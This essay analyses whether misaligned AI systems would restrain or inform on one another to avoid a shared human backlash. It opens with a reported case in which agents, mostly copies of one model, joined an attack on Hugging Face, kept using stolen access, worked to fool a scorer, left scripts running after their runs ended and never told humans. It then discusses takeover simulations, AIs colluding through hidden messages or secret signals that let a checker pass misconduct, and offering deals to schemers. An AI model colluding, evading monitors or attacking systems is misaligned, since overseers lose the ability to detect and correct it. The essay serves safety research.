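METR identified 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. More than 90% of them soon joined, so at most about 50 stayed out. Some of the other agents that took no part had probably stopped running before the attack.

Many of the agents knew that the attack lay outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. METR describes one agent that refused to take part because it recognised the attack as malicious. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using the stolen access. A third acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds but justified continuing on the grounds that its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. In this case, the example of other agents made misconduct easier.

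In the clearest case of one agent restraining another, an agent that had gained access to an email account asked the board for consent to write to the owner of a private dataset and request access to it. Another agent vetoed the idea because it would mean deceiving or pestering a real person, and the first agent obeyed. The vetoing agent used the same name as the one that had found the credentials for the attack on Hugging Face, so it apparently objected to one method while helping to lead the wider operation.

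No AI agent reported the misconduct to a human. METR searched all its transcripts and found between three and six agents that had considered it. Some decided that reporting was not their task, some saw no obvious way to do it and did not look for one, and others raised their concerns on the message board instead. One agent that came across a private key called for urgent containment, but it appealed to the group whose members had probably exposed the key. Responsible Care's members also kept their criticism inside the group, but they had an association to receive it and some interest in acting on it.

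METR does not report any agent warning that the attack could bring consequences for all of them. That is weak evidence that none did, because none of METR's 12 searches of the transcripts looked for such warnings. The nearest example is an agent that had found a useful method and considered keeping it off the board for a while, to avoid a "swarm" of users and a "service patch". METR thinks the agent may have had a wider human response in mind. The agent seems to have seen that overuse could spoil a shared opportunity, as in a fishery, but it considered keeping the method to itself rather than asking others for restraint.

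The investigators had to leave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR found that these copies often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying, and in one case played down an agent's deception. METR did not catch the copies lying but could not rule it out. If models tend to shield one another, the copies' analysis would probably make the agents look better than they were. The finding that nobody reported the attack is less affected, because a bias in the agents' favour would have made reports easier to find.

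### What the agents had to lose

The attack led to a penalty for most of the agents involved. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated the internal model, encrypted it and barred its own researchers from using it. GPT-5.6 Sol remained available. The penalty applied to the internal model as a whole, so every copy shared it, whether or not it had joined the attack.

The agents do not seem to have expected a backlash. They often discussed how to get past automated security checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to avoid detection by humans. In the cases METR saw where agents discussed altering their own transcripts, they were trying to fool the scorer. The incident therefore shows that agents can fail to police one another when they are not thinking about a backlash, but not what they would do if they expected one.

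It is also unclear whether the agents cared about the model's future. Some did look beyond the end of their own runs, passing on what they knew before they stopped or leaving scripts that would send the board information about the scorer after they had submitted their work. But these efforts served the agents' joint attempt to fool the scorer, not the model's standing with humans. Like a company about to leave its industry, an agent whose run is about to end may have little to lose from a bad reputation. METR did not study whether an agent would regard the shutdown of the model it runs on as its own loss.

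Finally, the agents were hardly independent. Nearly all were copies of the same model, and they had similar tasks and wanted the same information. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents' training had taught them to collaborate with other agents in some situations, which may explain why they helped strangers so readily. METR treats the attack as misaligned behaviour, so it resembles the conduct of misaligned AIs more closely than the games do. But separately built systems with different aims would have less reason to help one another and more reason to worry that another's misconduct might bring a penalty on them all.

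## Would independent misaligned AIs police one another to avoid a human backlash?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face do not seem to have expected a backlash. If misaligned AIs from different developers did expect one, they might police one another, but each could also tell people about the others in return for better treatment.

### The argument in steps

The reasoning that leads from a shared penalty to policing is as follows:

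1. Several misaligned AIs are in use at the same time, and their aims differ.
2. Each can pursue its aims better if people let it keep running.
3. People cannot reliably tell a safe AI system from an unsafe one.
4. So when people catch one system doing serious harm, they restrict or shut down many.
5. Each misaligned AI therefore loses when people catch another, and has a stake in how the others behave.
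6. At least one of them can change the others' behaviour for less than it would otherwise expect to lose.
7. So that system, at least, polices the others.

As Olson pointed out, a shared interest doesn't make anyone act on it, so whether misaligned AIs would police one another depends heavily on whether policing is easy enough for at least one of them. A misaligned AI also loses from another system's harm only if people discover it, so it could protect itself by hiding the harm as well as by preventing it.

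### What writers on AI risk expect

Writers on AI risk have mostly discussed parts of this argument, in essays and comments on specialist forums. Much of what they wrote was speculation about systems that did not exist at the time.

titotal (2024), in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, explains why a capable misaligned AI should worry about incompetent ones. The title refers to a video-game player who charges into battle before his team is ready and gets everyone killed. In titotal's simulation, 1,000 AIs secretly plan to take over the world. Each needs ten years to prepare an attack with, say, an 80% chance of success. But each has to estimate the time for itself, and the estimates are typically out by about two years. The AI that underestimates most attacks first, usually after about four years. Its attack probably fails and alerts people to the danger, which ruins the plans of the other 999.

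The result does not depend much on the exact figures. If each AI is equally likely to guess too early or too late, the first attack is fully prepared only if none of them guesses too early. For N independent AIs, that chance is 1 in 2ᴺ, or one in eight for three AIs and about one in a thousand for ten. titotal concedes that the argument would fail if AI improved so fast that a harmless system became unbeatable almost at once.

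The other 999 AIs would gain by stopping the first attacker. titotal accepts that a cartel might form to kill irrational AIs, but doubts it would last. Humans might detect it, a member could gain a lot by betraying it, and no member could be sure that its partners were rational. An early attack might also set off others, because the remaining AIs would expect a crackdown and have less reason to wait.

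*A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* predicts the opposite. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) The essay argues that even AIs hostile to one another would not "rat each other out", because they could negotiate with one another much faster than with people. It compares people to a tribe that tries to play two colonial powers off against each other. The powers talk to each other constantly and to the tribe only now and then, so they reach a bargain at the tribe's expense. Very capable AIs might also hide messages in ordinary text, or agree to build a joint successor whose aims combine their own.

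In a reply to the essay on LessWrong, one reader objected that the colonial powers mostly fought each other, while different tribes took different sides. The reader expected AIs that partly shared human values to side with people, and the others to form a rival bloc out of necessity. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* is also sceptical, because AIs may not have aims that anyone can write down and merge, and an AI may learn as little from another system's code as a person learns from someone else's brain scan.

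Other writers want to give misaligned AIs a reason to side with people. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), from an organisation that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, considers misaligned AIs that conspire against people but have at most about a 1% chance of gaining lasting power. These AIs should expect more capable models to replace them, so they could either help a later AI take over and hope for a reward, or help people. Redwood Research thinks people are usually the better partner, because they can negotiate now and the later AI can't. People might put money into a foundation that serves the AI's interests, and in return the AI could reveal its misalignment, the security holes it has found, and the secret signals that it and other AIs use to collude.

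Finnveden, in *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*, considers disunity among AIs a strong reason to make such offers, partly because people may need only one AI to accept. If three AIs each have an independent 20% chance of cooperating with people, the chance that at least one will is 49%. Offers that raised each AI's chance to 35% would raise the combined chance to 73%. With ten AIs at 50% each, at least one would almost certainly cooperate without any offers. Finnveden estimates that an ambitious programme, in which a leading company promises a tenth of its shares to cooperative AIs, would cut the risk of an AI takeover by only about 0.1 percentage points.

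The main disagreement is over whose promises an AI would believe. The colonial analogy assumes that AIs can bargain more easily with one another than with people. Finnveden thinks that people and misaligned AIs start from a similar position because both find it hard to make believable promises. He thinks people could gain the advantage by working at making theirs believable.

### What policing would mean for people

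Misaligned AIs might stop one another from doing harm, stop takeover attempts that are likely to fail, or help one another look safe. All three would reduce the number of incidents people hear about, but their consequences for people would be very different.

If one AI stops another from stealing data or sabotaging a power station, people benefit whatever its motive. But the benefit may last only while the first AI fears a backlash. An AI that expects to become strong enough to ignore people will lose that reason for restraint, and people may not notice when it does.

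If AIs prevented one another's premature takeover attempts, people would be safer in the short run but probably worse off later. When titotal ran the simulation with ten AIs, the first attack usually came after about seven and a half years, when it was unlikely to succeed. If the more patient AIs had held the others back until the tenth year, the first attack would have had an 80% chance of success, and people would have seen no failed attack before it. A failed attack may kill people, but the survivors would learn that AIs are a threat.

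Helping one another look safe is worse still, because harm may continue while people believe it has stopped. An AI that reviews another's work could overlook misconduct or inflate scores. Responsible Care suggests that a group can improve its reputation without behaving better, at least on pollution. The programme's plant tours had some value to neighbours, but misaligned AIs couldn't be so open about their aims.

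People can't tell from a clean record which kind of policing is going on. They would learn more if an AI that restrained another also reported it, because reporting gives up the secrecy that the other two kinds depend on. Whether an AI would report depends on what people do with the information.

### Ten AI systems with one fate

Suppose, as in the example of ten firms, that ten separate misaligned AIs are in use and that staying in operation is worth 100 to each. Each year, people have a 3% chance of catching a careless AI doing serious harm. An AI can cut this to 1% by holding back, but it then loses opportunities worth 5. If people catch any of the ten, they shut down all of them for good.

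A firm could suffer several incidents and pay for each, but people can shut down an AI only once, so the risks no longer add up. If no system holds back, the ten have a 74% chance (0.97¹⁰) of surviving the year, and each expects to lose 26. If all of them hold back, the chance is 90%, and each expects to lose about 15, including what it gives up by holding back. But a system that holds back alone reduces its expected loss from a shutdown by only 1.5, which is less than it gives up. As with the firms, no system holds back unless something else makes it.

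Suppose a system loses 4 by making one neighbour hold back, but also saves itself about 1.5. At least three systems would then have to share the loss of 4 before any of them gained. A system with more than about 260 at stake would gain by policing alone. One with 300 at stake expects to lose 79 if it does nothing, but 70 in total if it polices all nine others and holds back itself. Its own restraint is worthwhile only because the others are already holding back. Otherwise they could bring about the shutdown anyway, so its restraint would do less to prevent it.

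Now suppose that one ordinary system, with 100 at stake, has proof that the other nine are misaligned. If people would respond by shutting down all ten, informing costs it everything, so it keeps quiet. If they would spare the informer, it would face only its own 3% risk. Let q be its estimate of the chance that people will spare it. Its expected loss from informing is then

100 × (1 − q) + 3 × q

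If q is above 76%, this is less than the loss of 26 from staying quiet. If the ten are all holding back, the loss from staying quiet is only 15, so q has to be above 88% for informing to be the better choice. Good policing therefore makes informing less attractive, just as it gave firms less reason to leave their group.

| Human response | Loss from staying quiet if nobody holds back | Loss from staying quiet if everybody holds back | Loss from informing on the other nine |
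|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down all ten, with no exceptions | 26 | 15 | 100 |
| Shut down all but the informer, who is 50% sure of this | 26 | 15 | 52 |
| Shut down all but the informer, who is 90% sure of this | 26 | 15 | 13 |
| Shut down only systems caught doing harm | 3 | 6 | 3, less any reward |

The bottom row shows that a narrow response removes the reason to police, because a system's neighbours no longer endanger it. Restraint would mean giving up 5 to avoid losing 2. A system loses nothing by informing on its neighbours, but it gains nothing either unless people offer a reward or it wants its rivals gone.

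A system may also fear that another will inform first. If each of the other nine has a 5% chance of informing this year, there is a 37% chance that at least one will, in which case a system that has kept quiet loses everything. The expected loss from keeping quiet therefore rises from 26 to 54, so informing is the better choice even if the system thinks people are only about 50% likely to spare it. Other systems that reason the same way also become more likely to inform, just as depositors rush to withdraw money when they expect others to.

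The numbers are invented, and real AIs might find informing harder than the formula implies. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* suggested that revealing misalignment would hurt an AI so much that it might avoid even considering the offer unless it could do so in private.

### How the five conditions apply to AIs

In industry, whether companies policed one another depended on how large the largest stake was, how well members could see one another's conduct, how much power they had to punish it, how easily outsiders could tell them apart, and how long they expected to stay.

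A widely deployed AI system resembles the large firm that gains from policing even if no others help, because it would lose far more in a general shutdown than a system with a few specialised uses would. Finnveden suggests that some AIs may want wide deployment for its own sake, and that this could make them reluctant to admit to misaligned goals. A stake in wide deployment can therefore give an AI reason to restrain other systems, but also reason to help hide their misconduct. The size of that stake depends on the AI's aims, and one that cares only about its score on the current task loses little if people shut it down next year.

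AIs may see one another's conduct better than people do, especially inside one company, where a developer may have one system check another's work. Redwood Research worries that the two systems could recognise each other by a secret signal, and that the checker would then let misconduct pass. Systems at different companies usually run on separate computers and have little chance to watch one another. An AI's aims are even harder to see than its conduct, because a misaligned AI has to hide its aims from people and so also hides them from AIs that might be its partners.

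The laws that limit how companies punish one another might not deter a misaligned AI, which could block another AI's access to computers or delete its files. If people discovered this, they might treat it as another case of dangerous AI behaviour and begin the backlash that the sabotage was supposed to prevent. Threatening to report another AI to people wouldn't work either if the AIs expected people to respond by shutting them all down, because the AI that carried out the threat would lose as much as its target.

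People can tell AI products apart by name, but they can't tell a system's aims from its name, and an unsafe system can give the same assurances as a safe one. To separate its reputation from that of other AIs, a misaligned AI would have to give people something they could check. One of Finnveden's examples is an innocent-looking prompt that reliably makes other copies of the same model misbehave. An AI that knew such a prompt for a rival's model could share it, and people could test it the same day. This is easier to verify than a promise of good behaviour, so AIs may find it easier to separate themselves by exposing others than by proving themselves safe.

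An AI that is about to be replaced has little to lose from a later backlash. If a stake of 100 represents ten years in use, a system with six months left has a stake of 5, and making a neighbour hold back saves it less than 0.1. Its best options may be a deal with people or a desperate attempt of its own. titotal expects the weakest AIs to be the most desperate, because they know better AIs are coming. So the systems with the most reason to police others are probably not the ones most likely to cause an incident.

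A system about to be replaced would still care about a backlash if its successor shared its aims. Redwood Research suggests that developers make shared aims less likely by changing the data they use from one generation to the next. That would make it harder for successive models to collude, but it would also give an outgoing model less reason to care whether other systems show restraint.

A misaligned AI may also fear later AIs more than it fears people. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* identifies this fear as a basis for deals between people and early AIs, because neither can be confident that later AIs will share their aims. A comment on *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* describes a tabletop exercise in which the AIs, all misaligned, refused to start a rapid cycle of self-improvement because they didn't think they could control the result.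 The exercise only shows what its participants found plausible, and real systems may behave differently. But fear of later AIs would be a motive for restraint that doesn't depend on a human backlash.

### Objections to the comparison with companies

Unlike companies, misaligned AIs would have no legal contracts, long histories or trade associations where they could meet openly, so they might be unable to organise anything like Responsible Care. Lacking these would be a bigger obstacle to lasting agreements than to brief cooperation. The agents on the message board made rules for themselves within days, but they wanted the same information and benefited from cooperating almost at once. To prevent a backlash, AIs would have to give something up now to avoid a loss that may never come, and rely on partners whose promises are hard to check.

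Another LessWrong reader argued that collusion is unlikely because developers can build systems that forget each request after answering it. Such a system doesn't know who sent the request or whether anyone is watching. This design would be an effective barrier where developers use it. But an AI agent that works for hours and keeps files can work around its lack of memory, and the agents in the July attack left information for later agents. The people who deploy AIs therefore partly determine how much misaligned ones can cooperate.

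Thousands of copies of a model with the same aims may amount to one party, more like the plants of a single company than an industry. Counting them as independent would make Finnveden's calculation too optimistic, since ten copies that reason alike may all cooperate or all refuse. It would also affect titotal's result, because ten copies that make the same mistake about when to attack don't provide ten separate chances of an early failure.

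The number of independent misaligned AIs could therefore be small. That would make policing easier, by Olson's argument about small groups, and informing less likely. Copies may not always act alike, though. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* contrasts a scenario in which every copy of a model goes rogue together with one in which only one person's copy does. If people would respond to one rogue copy by withdrawing the whole model, the other copies might have a reason to restrain that copy. But they would have to care what happened to the model, and it is unclear whether the agents in the July attack did.

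AIs may also lack stable aims, seeming to want one thing in one conversation and something else in the next. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* accepts this but holds that simple deals could still work, since an AI only has to behave better when it gets an offer and respond to whether people keep it. In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Alexa Pan of Redwood Research similarly suggests that AIs only need to "act like they're able to make deals".

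This reply works well for deals but less well for policing. An AI could answer a single question about another system in exchange for a reward without having any long-term plan. To police others, it would have to make sacrifices repeatedly, in different settings, for the sake of its own future. Unstable aims would make that unlikely, so they are a stronger objection to policing than to informing.

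The backlash might be narrow. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that when an AI misbehaves, companies usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without establishing the cause. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) shows how even a convincing warning might fail to produce joint action, because each company fears losing its place in the race and so sets too high a threshold of risk for acting. The events of 2026 also fit a narrow response better than a broad one.

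If people usually punish only the culprit, most of the shared penalty disappears. Suppose that in the ten-system example people always shut down the culprit but have only a 10% chance of shutting down the others too. A system would then need more than 2,000 at stake, rather than 260, to gain from policing a neighbour on its own. A misaligned AI that hoped to control much of the world's resources one day might have that much to lose, but most systems probably wouldn't.

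Past behaviour may be a poor guide to how people would respond to a much worse incident. titotal points to the 2001 terrorist attacks in the United States, which led to decades of airport security checks, and to Chernobyl, which slowed nuclear power for a long time. An AI's choice would depend on the response it expected, so one that had learned from the events of 2026 would have less reason to police others than one that expected a response like the one after Chernobyl.

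### Whether to restrict one system or all of them

People could decide in advance how broadly to respond to an incident, and there are serious arguments for both broad and narrow responses. If the training methods that produced one misaligned AI also produced others, an incident involving one is evidence about the rest. Restricting all of them would then be a reasonable precaution, much as it was reasonable for investors to mark down companies with plants like the one that had exploded. A broad response also protects people from misaligned AIs they haven't identified, and they don't have to decide which AI's accusations to believe. It also gives every AI a reason to stop the others from causing harm.

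The threat of a broad response gives AIs an equally good reason to hide harm that has already happened. It could unite rival AIs, since any AI that exposed another would lose everything too. A system that expects people to shut it down whatever it does also has nothing to lose by attacking, which is why titotal thinks one attack could set off several more. And people would give up useful systems that had caused no harm.

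A response aimed only at the offending AI leaves the others with something to lose and can reward those that inform. It also lets people keep the benefits of systems that appear to be safe. But it depends on people identifying the right culprit. A misaligned AI could falsely accuse a rival, which would win it people's trust and remove a competitor. Even if the accusation were true, the informer might be just as dangerous as the system it exposed. If AIs became far more capable than people, people might be unable to judge disputes between them.

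A compromise would be to restrict all similar systems after a serious incident, except any that had come forward with evidence people could check. Antitrust authorities similarly grant immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess. The exception would encourage informing only if AIs expected people to honor it. In the example, informing was worthwhile with a 90% chance of being spared, but not with a 50% chance.

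An AI company can promise not to retire an AI that informs on others, but it can't guarantee this, because a government could order a shutdown. Redwood Research proposes that companies build a record of keeping smaller promises to AIs, and that independent trustees hold the money promised to them. It also recognises that an AI might accept the payment and then break its word in ways that nobody could detect. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* is most optimistic about paying for evidence of misalignment that people can verify immediately, because this requires less trust.

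Finnveden advises against trying to deter or threaten AIs into good behaviour, which he fears would lead "down a very dark road". He thinks companies may, for example, retrain a system against its wishes, but should never do something precisely because an AI wouldn't want it. By that standard, people could shut down ten systems because they believed all ten were dangerous, but not to frighten other systems into policing one another.

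People could also shut down all ten systems and still reward the one that came forward, for example by funding a cause it cared about. In the ten-system example, the AI would then do better by informing if the expected value of the reward to it was more than 74, the difference between the loss from certain shutdown and the expected loss from staying quiet. This would protect people from the informer as well as from the systems it exposed.

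Such a payment would appeal only to an AI that valued something besides staying in operation. One reader of Finnveden's notes proposed that people keep a copy of every retired AI and run it from time to time, so that shutdown would not be final. Another replied that an AI with a task to finish would resist storage too, because it couldn't do the task while stored.
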